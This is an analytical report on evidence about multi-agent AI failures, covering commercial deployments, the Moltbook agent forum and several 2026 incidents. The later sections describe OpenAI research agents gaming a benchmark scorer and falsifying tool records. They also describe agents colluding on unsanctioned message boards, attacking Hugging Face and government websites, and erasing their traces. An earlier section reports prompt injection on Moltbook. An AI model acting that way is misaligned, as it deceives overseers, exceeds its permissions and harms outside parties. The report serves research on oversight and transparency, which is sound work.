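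Outsiders can read Anthropic's classification prompts, but they can't repeat the analysis without the transcripts. Privacy constraints prevented even Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. The company also has a commercial interest in its agents appearing safe, although it published several findings that make the reassuring figures less certain.

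Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through technical work. An earlier analysis of usage data from the AI search company Perplexity, which Anthropic cites, found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. These findings help establish what people use agents for, but task counts don't measure how often agents fail to coordinate.

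### Engineering accounts and public code

Some companies describe how they built particular systems, as Anthropic's engineers did in 2025. Pan and colleagues class these accounts as demonstrations, which usually cover a single system or a controlled scenario. The company also decides which failures to mention. Lumivate counted the faults its own checks had missed, but it studied only one ordering agent.

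*Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) outlines a tutorial by authors from Georgetown University, Bloomberg, Salesforce, Microsoft and Bayer, with case studies of deployment in areas such as finance, biomedical research and software engineering. It lists hallucination, deadlocks, drift and cascading errors as failure modes. A deadlock, in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed, is a form of miscoordination, and cascading errors are also on Reid and colleagues' list. People who build such systems are well placed to know that these failures occur, but the outline contains no transcripts or counts, so an outsider can't verify a case or calculate a rate.

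Outsiders can check more when code is public. Companies often run agents in containers, packages that hold a program and the software it needs. A platform can stop or replace a container at any time, for example to install an update. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied how this affects an agent's saved work. They looked for public projects that used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They selected 433 systems from 225,367 candidates, keeping only projects that had at least ten stars from other users and included files for running the agent in a container.

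The researchers used official documentation to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment should provide. Of the 265 systems that needed to keep conversations, memories or paused work between requests, 99 would lose them if the process restarted and 110 if the platform replaced the container. To test their reading of the code, they caused such events in 12 systems. Fourteen of the 16 failures they predicted occurred, and all seven guarantees they expected to hold did.

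Such faults can look like coordination failures. Suppose one of the insurer's agents pays $4,200 for a kitchen, and the platform stops its container before the agent records the payment. When the agent resumes from its last saved step, it may pay again. An investigator who found two identical payments might think two agents had duplicated each other's work. Mastouri and colleagues identified 87 systems that act on the outside world and can resume or retry, but they couldn't tell from the code how many would repeat an action harmfully.

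A restart could also erase the fraud agent's warning before the orchestrator read it. This would look like a communication failure, even though both agents had worked correctly. None of Reid and colleagues' six failure modes obviously covers this case. Hammond and colleagues would probably exclude it from their framework, since a single agent can lose its memory in the same way. A company that wants to measure coordination failures therefore needs to record restarts too.

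The 99 and 110 systems are 37.4 and 41.5 per cent of the relevant projects. These percentages measure the share of projects that would lose saved work if a certain event occurred, not how often this happened in commercial use. Public projects may be less carefully built than an insurer's private system, and some may have few users. The results don't distinguish systems with one agent from those with several. Unlike the interviews and Anthropic's data, however, the evidence and the tools for causing failures are available for others to check.

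### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a public forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its agents have many owners and no shared business task, so their behaviour is poor evidence about how an insurer's agents process claims. But researchers can read the agents' messages, which they can rarely do in a commercial system.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents over eight months for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Most discussions consisted of many direct replies rather than long exchanges. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels and rarely more than seven.

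This limits what the forum data can show about cascades, because an error has few chances to pass through many agents within one thread. The analysis of reply chains also left out discussions with 100 or more comments, which made up 0.49 per cent of posts but contained about 62 per cent of all comments. Longer cascades could have occurred in those discussions.

Votes might seem to offer a test of conformity bias. De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes grew roughly in proportion to

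(number of comments)^0.79.

A discussion with ten times as many comments would therefore have about 6.2 times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. But an agent may be able to see a post's score before it votes, and there is no record of how it would have voted without seeing it, so the pattern isn't enough to establish whether the agents were following one another.

It is also unclear which posts are the agents' own work. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that define each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A flaw in the platform also let people post directly under an agent's name.

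In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. Many agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so regular posts suggest automation and irregular ones suggest that a person stepped in. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval.

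Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Both have a mean interval of 4 hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18 and the second about 1.3. Li classed values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced.

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the two-week sample had made the five posts that Li required. Of these, 15.3 per cent appeared autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between. The autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent during the busiest period before a platform shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the burst of activity after it.

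Timing is an uncertain guide to human influence, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an autonomous agent can post irregularly if it loses its server. An agent with intervals of 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours has a CoV of 1.2, even if nobody prompted it. Li also examined the wording of posts and the profiles of agents' owners. Either could have supported the classification, but neither was associated with timing. Li interprets them as separate dimensions of human influence, but the lack of association could also mean that timing measures human influence badly.

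The strongest support comes from the 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but an owner who quickly reconnects an agent doesn't necessarily write its posts.

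Other researchers reached a very different figure in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), estimating from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters. Neither study had records of what people typed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which strongly suggests automation, but did not verify that every account belonged to an agent. It also had no comparable human forum for judging whether the patterns were specific to agents.

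These doubts matter most for the claims that made Moltbook famous. Agents appeared to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, which might have counted as evidence of emergent agency. Li traced six viral phenomena and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments in the sample, with posts less than a second apart. Li attributes this to bot farming, the mass use of automated accounts, though it could look like collusion between agents.

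Moltbook provides better evidence about security. *When Agents Talk* reports that people used the platform for large spam campaigns and for prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to hijack any agent that reads it. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found such instructions in 2.6 per cent of content. Attackers therefore do try to reach agents through a shared network, as Hammond and colleagues anticipate in their framework. The 2.6 per cent figure measures only attempts, so it cannot be used to estimate how many agents obeyed.

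### Why most failure modes are missing

The commercial sources contain little direct evidence about the six failure modes in Reid and colleagues' framework.

| Failure mode | Evidence from commercial use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Yang and colleagues name cascading errors | Documented cases and counts |
| Inter-agent communication failures | No direct evidence | Linked messages between agents |
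| Monoculture collapse | Nine of 22 systems in Pan and colleagues' survey use one model | The number of agents and their joint errors |
| Conformity bias | No direct evidence | Each agent's answer before it saw the others' |
| Deficient theory of mind | No direct evidence | What each agent assumed about the others |
| Mixed motive dynamics | No direct evidence | Each agent's targets and linked actions |

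The missing failures may be rare or unrecorded, or companies may prevent them by keeping their systems simple. None of these studies has the denominator needed to show that the failures are rare.

The evidence for prevention is better. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, the typical number of steps before human input rose. Teams said they limited autonomy to keep systems reliable and to control time and cost. Conflict between agents with different owners may also have had few chances to arise, since only five of the 67 systems mainly served other software, and some of that software may not have been agents. This count is only a rough indication, because an agent that serves a person can still negotiate with someone else's agent.

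Simplicity is a less convincing explanation for the absence of communication failures, because even a short, fixed workflow needs to pass information from one step to the next. These failures are also easy to miss when a survey has no category for them and a developer can't link related requests, so it is more likely that some occurred and went unrecorded. Monoculture is harder to judge, because using a single model makes a system simpler to run but may make its agents' errors more alike.

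A simple system can also have few failures without coordinating better than a complex one. Suppose the insurer's agents lose important information in 0.5 per cent of hand-offs, and that these losses are independent. With three hand-offs per claim, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^3, or about 1.5 per cent. If adjusters catch four in five of the resulting errors, about three claims in 1,000 end in a wrong payment.

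With 40 hand-offs, the chance of at least one error rises to 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 per cent, although the agents are no worse at any single hand-off. Even if the adjusters caught the same proportion of errors, about 36 claims in 1,000 would be paid wrongly. If the insurer had counted only wrong payments while the system was small, it would have had no reason to expect the increase.

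## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about the frameworks

The main agent incidents of 2026 arose in OpenAI's internal runs, not in its customers' production systems. In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards, and most of the agents ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. The incidents can therefore show that a failure mode exists, and sometimes how it works, but not how often to expect it in production systems such as an insurer's claims agents.

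Unlike the commercial sources, the 2026 incidents let outsiders read thousands of messages that agents wrote to one another and, in the main case, let investigators read the agents' chains of thought.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

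The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs from 7 July and meant each agent to work alone. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service. Late on 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

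By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But after reading the benchmark's paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find material that would reveal how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

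As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer never did the transcript review that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

One agent, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. (The brackets replace part of its name that OpenAI redacted.) It had the same task as the agent that started the board and took over that agent's notes. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that led back to it. This suggests a wide reach, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 48 per cent.

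Some of the work could end the run of the agent that did it. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent tried to delay, another argued that its task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have then gone ahead. A second volunteer still had a very large budget but put its own prospects near zero and concluded "Sacrifice rational." Both had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it, so they thought they were giving up little. Agents also usually shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks and didn't seem to rely on others' work without contributing, which is better evidence of a general tendency to help.

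Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another considered emailing a real researcher to get access to a dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it. But such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

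### How the investigators reached these findings

Wijk and colleagues had two main records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought. OpenAI found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of an intrusion, so they would have been a poor sample for estimating how many agents took part. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 runs, chosen because they had accessed the main board during the week of the attack.

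To check how complete their set of transcripts was, the investigators sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it, because most had small gaps.

Agents had also falsified tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. The board provides a partial check because it was a separate record, and the investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages there but never saw one succeed. The evidence that agents communicated and divided up work is therefore stronger than the evidence of what any one agent did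 at a particular step.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators couldn't read them all. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say these agents were often unreliable. The agents missed important findings, made errors that nobody caught for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 per cent of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model misled them.

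Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues mistakenly thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of some large project. It was the name of the agent that had started the board, though in most messages it referred to that agent's successor. The finding that a single agent assigned work to so many others depends on this correction.

Some results depend more than others on a model's judgement. The message counts came from matching fixed text patterns, so anyone with the data could repeat them. Analysis agents labelled the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 as wanting to help peers. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. The first two counts could be high because the analysis agents applied labels too readily, and the chains of thought they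 read may not show what drove the 100 agents.

Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate. The investigation began because something had gone wrong, OpenAI set its scope, and its main transcripts came from agents that had found the board. The 700 attackers were 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents on the board, but would be 3.5 per cent of all the agents launched if OpenAI launched 20,000. Neither figure gives an insurer the probability that agents will collude, because nobody has published how many had the opportunity.

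Wijk and colleagues did not compare the incident with similar runs in which nothing happened. They argue, plausibly, that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat and so led them to the board. But if 30 per cent of 20,000 agents had impossible tasks, then 6,000 did, five times the number that joined, so an impossible task was evidently not enough by itself. Whether an agent with an impossible task joined may have depended on the model, the budget or luck. Finding out would require transcripts from the agents that stayed away.

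A freak accident is still an unlikely explanation. Agents had used a similar board in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. Within about a day of the new runs starting, other agents had set up two more, and the agent that set up the second didn't know about the first. However, these aren't independent repetitions. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned boards during training since May, so the July agents may have already learned to use them.

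### Two reconstructions from public traces

Outsiders uncovered further activity without access to OpenAI's records. On 4 September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) described about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public wikis, mostly on a German one that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an independent research group, had reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history with three colleagues.

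The agents had timed research tasks, usually five questions in a row with waits in between. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. From 24 May they posted lists of useful links, and from 16 June they addressed one another directly and pooled answers. According to TechSpot, some agents could reply almost at once because others had already answered their questions. When a moderator began to delete their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

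The researchers could establish from the posts alone what agents wrote, when they wrote it and often whom they were answering. For example, one agent shared a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The posts document a method passing from one agent to another, but the only evidence that it worked is the second agent's report.

Without access to the agents' chains of thought, the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents regarded the sharing as cheating. They were also unsure whether the runs were for training or testing. An agent that copied an answer and posted nothing would not appear in the edit history, so the 18,000 posts show that agents cooperated, but not what share of them did or how much it raised their scores.

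The first evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. TechSpot lists names in the style of OpenAI, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT, and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. The names and the Azure traffic were weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name and many companies use Azure. The visits were stronger evidence, because OpenAI-related addresses first appeared on 21 June and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters had published the story. SiliconANGLE adds that the company regarded it as another instance of misalignment it had already documented. OpenAI's confirmation established where the agents came from, but not every detail of the reconstruction.

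The agents in the wiki case were looking up statistics, which is harmless work, so the events of July can't be explained by saying that agents need a hacking task to begin cooperating without permission. It is less clear whether the two cases count as separate evidence. Nightingale's researchers believe that different groups of agents were involved. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the wiki explains why messages in July began with "zz". The first message on the main July board already had that prefix, and OpenAI had erased the previous board two days earlier, so the agent that wrote the message can't have copied the prefix from there. The agent may have learned the convention in training, or it may have chosen the letters independently because they put an entry at the end of an alphabetical list.

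The second reconstruction, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, appeared on 23 September. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the AI research organisation Transluce, examined the public records of a service that checks web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of queries that appeared to come from agents looking for data. They trace this activity to 6 March with some confidence, and to November 2025 with less.

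On three occasions the agents tried to hack the source of the data after ordinary methods had failed. The targets were an American university library, the website Data USA and an Australian government health agency. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts and no sign that any succeeded. They link the last two targets, but not the library, to the wiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing match, and because a related stream of queries collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This attribution is weaker than Nightingale's because it depends on resemblance to another case. On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think those incidents probably overlap with the ones they reported.

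These records are less useful than the wiki posts for testing a framework about groups. A list of queries alone doesn't show whether one agent or a hundred sent them, or whether the senders ever exchanged a message. An agent that turns to hacking when a search fails could do so alone, which would put the case outside Hammond and colleagues' framework. The Transluce study does show that the techniques became more elaborate between November and June. Cable and colleagues consider this consistent with agents learning the techniques over several training runs, but say it isn't proof.

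Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) extended the list within days of the wiki report, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new gathering places. On 1 October the firm Asymmetric Security reported signs that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites between March and September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) notes that the firm found these signs in 48 hours using only public data, and that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since reported similar incidents.

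These totals grow with the number of people searching, so they don't show whether the behaviour became more common. They could also be too low, because Asymmetric Security found that agents had tried to erase their traces or make them inaccessible, and such a search would miss any site that keeps no public record.

### The incidents against the frameworks

The table compares the main claims of the two frameworks with these observations. "Foreseen" means the framework had already named the failure and its mechanism. "In general terms" means one of the framework's headings covers the event, but the setting or mechanism differs from the one described. People who classify events in hindsight are likely to be generous to the frameworks, so the vaguer matches deserve little credit.

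| Claim | What the incidents add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cooperate to a third party's cost (collusion, Hammond and colleagues) | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together | Foreseen |
| Copies of one model collude | About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one model | Foreseen only in general terms |
| Numbers make new attacks possible (multi-agent security, Hammond and colleagues) | Agents specialised and built on one another's results | Foreseen |
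| A group has capabilities that no member has (emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues) | Agents obtained information that no single run could have collected | Foreseen only in general terms |
| A group has goals that no member has (emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues) | Agents wrote of helping a "collective", but each already had a reason to cheat | Not decidable |
| Better models coordinate better but collude more (Hammond and colleagues; in part Reid and colleagues) | Evidence on two models from one week | Not decidable |
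| Agents misread messages and one another (Reid and colleagues) | One agent accidentally posed as another and set off an unwanted action | Foreseen |
| Agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors (conformity bias, Reid and colleagues) | Over 90 per cent of active agents joined an attack that many recognised as out of scope | Foreseen only in general terms |
| Agents with the same model fail together (monoculture collapse, Reid and colleagues) | Hundreds tried to defeat a check that did not exist | Not decidable |
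| Agents meet their own targets and damage the whole (mixed motives, Reid and colleagues) | Agents risked their own tasks for the group | Not foreseen |
| The organisation's way of connecting agents shapes how they fail (Reid and colleagues) | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate connected themselves | Not foreseen |
| Most risks to organisations come from agents that lack capability (Reid and colleagues) | Highly capable agents acted on a mistaken belief | Not decidable |

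The incidents support Hammond and colleagues most strongly on collusion. Before July, their strongest field case was the German petrol stations, where investigators had to infer collusion from prices. The board contains the messages themselves, and the transcripts record agents agreeing to help while noting that the activity was out of scope. The case also shows that language-model agents will collude outside experiments designed to make them do so.

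Unlike petrol stations, which each profit from high prices, most of the July agents gained little from answering a stranger's question. A general disposition to help other agents, which training may have produced, explains the sharing better than each agent's incentives do. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports, from interviews with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to exchange messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. An insurer can respond to agents that collude for gain by changing what it rewards, but that may do little about agents that help one another out of habit.

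The published counts allow a rough check of whether copies of the same model collude more readily. Of the 1,196 transcripts from the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol supplied 5 per cent of the 700 attackers, about 35 Sol agents joined the attack, or 29 per cent of those that had interacted with the board, compared with about 665 research-model agents, or 62 per cent. The model with more copies therefore had the higher rate of joining, as one would expect if agents cooperated most with copies of the same model. But OpenAI described the research model as highly persistent, and the two groups may also have had different budgets and starting times. A proper test would mix the models in different proportions and keep everything else the same.

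On emergent agency, the evidence for a group capability is fairly good. A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so no agent can observe its own scoring. Several arranged for details of the scoring to reach the board after they had finished, and one revealed part of how the scorer ran. Only other agents could use that information, because the run that obtained it was already over. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Nobody has tested this by giving one agent the combined budget of several hundred.

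The evidence for a group goal is much weaker. Agents with impossible tasks already had their own reasons to cheat, and the board mostly connected efforts already under way. Talk of a "collective" may just be a convenient way to refer to the other agents. Such talk was also uncommon on the wiki. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts three posts that used the word "swarm". Better evidence would be an agent that wanted to stop and continued only because the group had decided to. The closest case is the volunteer that hesitated before risking its run, but it gave its own poor prospects as one reason to proceed.

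The agents' mistake about the scorer fits three of Reid and colleagues' failure modes. It could be monoculture collapse, if copies of one model read the same paper and each drew the same wrong conclusion. It could be conformity bias, if agents accepted what they read on the board. It could also be a cascade, because the agent that started the board passed the mistake to its successor, which then organised hundreds of other agents based on it. The existing transcripts could distinguish these explanations. If agents that had read the paper made the mistake before they found the board, the shared model or a misleading paper would be the more likely cause.

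Other errors on the board did not last. One agent predicted a wave of system restarts from very little data and called on a team to prepare, but others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. This error may have been corrected sooner because any agent could check it by waiting, whereas an agent could test the belief about the scorer only by ending its own run. Two examples can't establish this, but they suggest that in ordinary systems like the insurer's, shared errors should last longest where agents receive no feedback, as with forged invoices that nobody audits.

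The two "not foreseen" verdicts concern the framework that should have fitted best, since OpenAI controlled every agent and this was therefore a governed environment. But Reid and colleagues describe how failures depend on the connections an organisation gives its agents, and these agents made their own connections. The claim may still be correct, but a company that lists only its official connections will apply it to the wrong system. For example, if an insurer's agents share a document store, they may be able to communicate through it even if its designers didn't intend that.

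The agents also did the opposite of what Reid and colleagues expect from mixed motives. In their example, a stock agent meets its own target at the company's expense. In July, some agents gave up their own chance of success to help other agents, and the damage fell on OpenAI and an outside company. If the insurer monitored each agent's score, the first kind of failure would show up only as suspiciously good results, and the second might look like a chance crash.

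The incidents clearly count against Reid and colleagues' decision to stress the limits of agents' capabilities, since the agents organised a large attack over several days and altered their own records. Reid and colleagues also treated deception as a side effect of agents having separate targets, but in these incidents agents with a common aim developed it together, and more than 15 per cent of the chief coordinator's assignments involved manipulating transcripts. In their stated reasoning, though, the agents were nearly always trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive people.

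A defender could answer that the claim was about most risks in most organisations in mid-2025, and that a spectacular case a year later, inside a developer's tests, can't show what usually goes wrong at an insurance company. The defender could add that incompetence played a large part even here, because the agents had the right answers within hours and then spent days trying to hide how they had obtained them. Both points are fair, and they are why the verdict is "not decidable". But the incident also shows that one failure can involve both lack of capability and misuse of capability, since these agents were skilled enough to cause serious harm and mistaken about why they needed to.

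## Why companies hold the records back

Wijk and colleagues read transcripts that outsiders almost never see. For most deployed agents, companies don't even publish the results of their own safety tests. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

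Eight of the 45 items concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries for these items were empty. Agents for business workflows, the kind an insurer would buy, had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of these entries empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. They gave every company four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The index also covers summaries and policies, not transcripts. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety items, and even that information wouldn't let an outsider calculate how often its subagents misread one another. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found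 plenty of public information about what agents can do and little about their safety. They used different criteria, though, so the two editions don't establish a trend.

Companies have several reasons for withholding these records, some much better than others. Many of these reasons apply to publication but not to controlled access, in which selected researchers read the records under agreed conditions.

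### Personal data and promises to customers

The file on the burst pipe contains the policyholder's name, address and bank details, and photographs of her home. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data include any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly. Deleting her name is therefore not enough if someone could still identify her from the street and the date of the flood. She also gave the insurer this information to get her kitchen repaired, and had no reason to expect strangers to read it.

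Agents make personal data harder to find, because they can move it to unexpected places. Reid and colleagues warn that even agents working correctly may pass details from personnel, financial or legal records to agents in other departments. If 100,000 claim files contain 20 identifying details each, software that removes 99 per cent of them still leaves 20,000 in the files.

This is a very good reason not to publish the files, but a weaker reason to refuse researchers access. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, if there are safeguards. The insurer still needs a legal basis for sharing and must limit what it shares. It could replace names with codes, let researchers read the files on its own computers, and allow them to take away only totals.

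Contracts can be a stricter barrier. The developer of the insurer's model may have promised to keep the insurer's prompts and outputs confidential, or to delete them within days. Such promises protect the insurer's business information as well as its policyholders, and many companies would not put sensitive work through a model without them. If the developer has deleted the records as promised, it cannot share them. If it promised only confidentiality, whether it can share them depends on the contract's wording. A clause that allows disclosure to auditors may not cover academic researchers, in which case the developer has good grounds to refuse them until the insurer agrees.

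Developers could ask for that agreement when they renew contracts. However, the customers that agree may be the ones that run their systems most carefully, so the failure rate in their logs could be lower than the rate across all customers.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

American and European law protects business information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The insurer's prompts could qualify, since they show how it divides up a claim and when it accepts a builder's price. For a developer, the most sensitive part of a transcript is often the chain of thought. A developer that published it could never make it secret again, and a rival could train a cheaper model to imitate the reasoning.

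The July investigation shows that a developer can protect these secrets without keeping researchers out. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts, and they quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to the company. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld the size of some agents' budgets and some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

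Not every company treats an agent's reasoning as secret, either. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show users detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and another six show a summary.

Heavy redaction can still make a log useless for research. Staufer told Free Malaysia Today that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the underlying model. A company is also likely to regard those parts as its own invention. If the insurer removed every prompt, researchers could see that the coverage agent answered "covered", but not whether its instructions required a one-word answer.

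An outside reviewer who sees both the full and redacted versions of a report can check whether a company has used trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold information. METR (2025) did this for a report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. A similar check on transcripts would take much longer.

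Some records would also help attackers. The July transcripts describe ways to break into systems and falsify tool records, and Wijk and colleagues left out the names of outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Publishing a working method before the affected company has fixed the flaw could lead to another attack. That risk justifies delaying publication, and perhaps permanently removing a few passages, but not denying access to vetted researchers, who may be the people best able to find the flaw.

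Records of most coordination failures contain much less that an attacker could use. Knowing that two agents understood "covered" differently doesn't help anyone break into an insurer. A fraudster could benefit from learning that claims under $5,000 skip the fraud agent, but the insurer could disguise that figure. Developers also have experience with outsiders reporting flaws. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the index have a programme for receiving or rewarding these reports, and the usual practice is to fix a flaw before publishing it.

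### Liability, reputation and competition law

If an insurer's logs show that it underpaid 500 claims, they could help those policyholders sue. Its lawyers may therefore advise it not to study the problem in writing, because a company that investigates its failures creates evidence that a competitor that doesn't investigate won't have.

In the United States, legal privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule covers material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects an ordinary claims log just because a lawyer has read it. The insurer can reasonably withhold its lawyers' analysis, and sharing that analysis with researchers might forfeit the protection. The insurer would rather not share the underlying logs either because it fears liability, but the underpaid policyholders have at least as strong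 an interest in someone finding the error.

Lawmakers could reduce this fear by protecting analyses that companies produce for safety research, while leaving the original records available to courts. American law already gives similar protection to certain analyses that hospitals share with patient-safety organisations.

Reid and colleagues say public reports of agent failures are scarce because of concerns about reputation, and expect this to continue until a system fails "spectacularly and publicly". They offer this as an explanation but don't measure how many failures go unreported. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable economic findings, and that at least two employees had left over this. The allegation is about research on jobs, so it is only weak evidence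 of how OpenAI treats agent logs.

Companies have a legitimate complaint about how the public reads failure counts. Suppose one insurer audits 10,000 claims and reports 50 wrong payments, while another audits 1,000 and reports five. Both have an error rate of 0.5 per cent, but a headline could make the more careful company look ten times worse. This risk justifies publishing the number of cases checked and letting the company correct mistakes before publication, but it doesn't justify turning researchers away.

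Staying silent can also damage a company's reputation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had not explained how its models worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had posted 13 points he wanted someone to explore. Five days later, OpenAI agreed to the investigation he took part in. Public pressure may have influenced that decision, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

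A company also risks less by publishing its failures when other companies' failures are public too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

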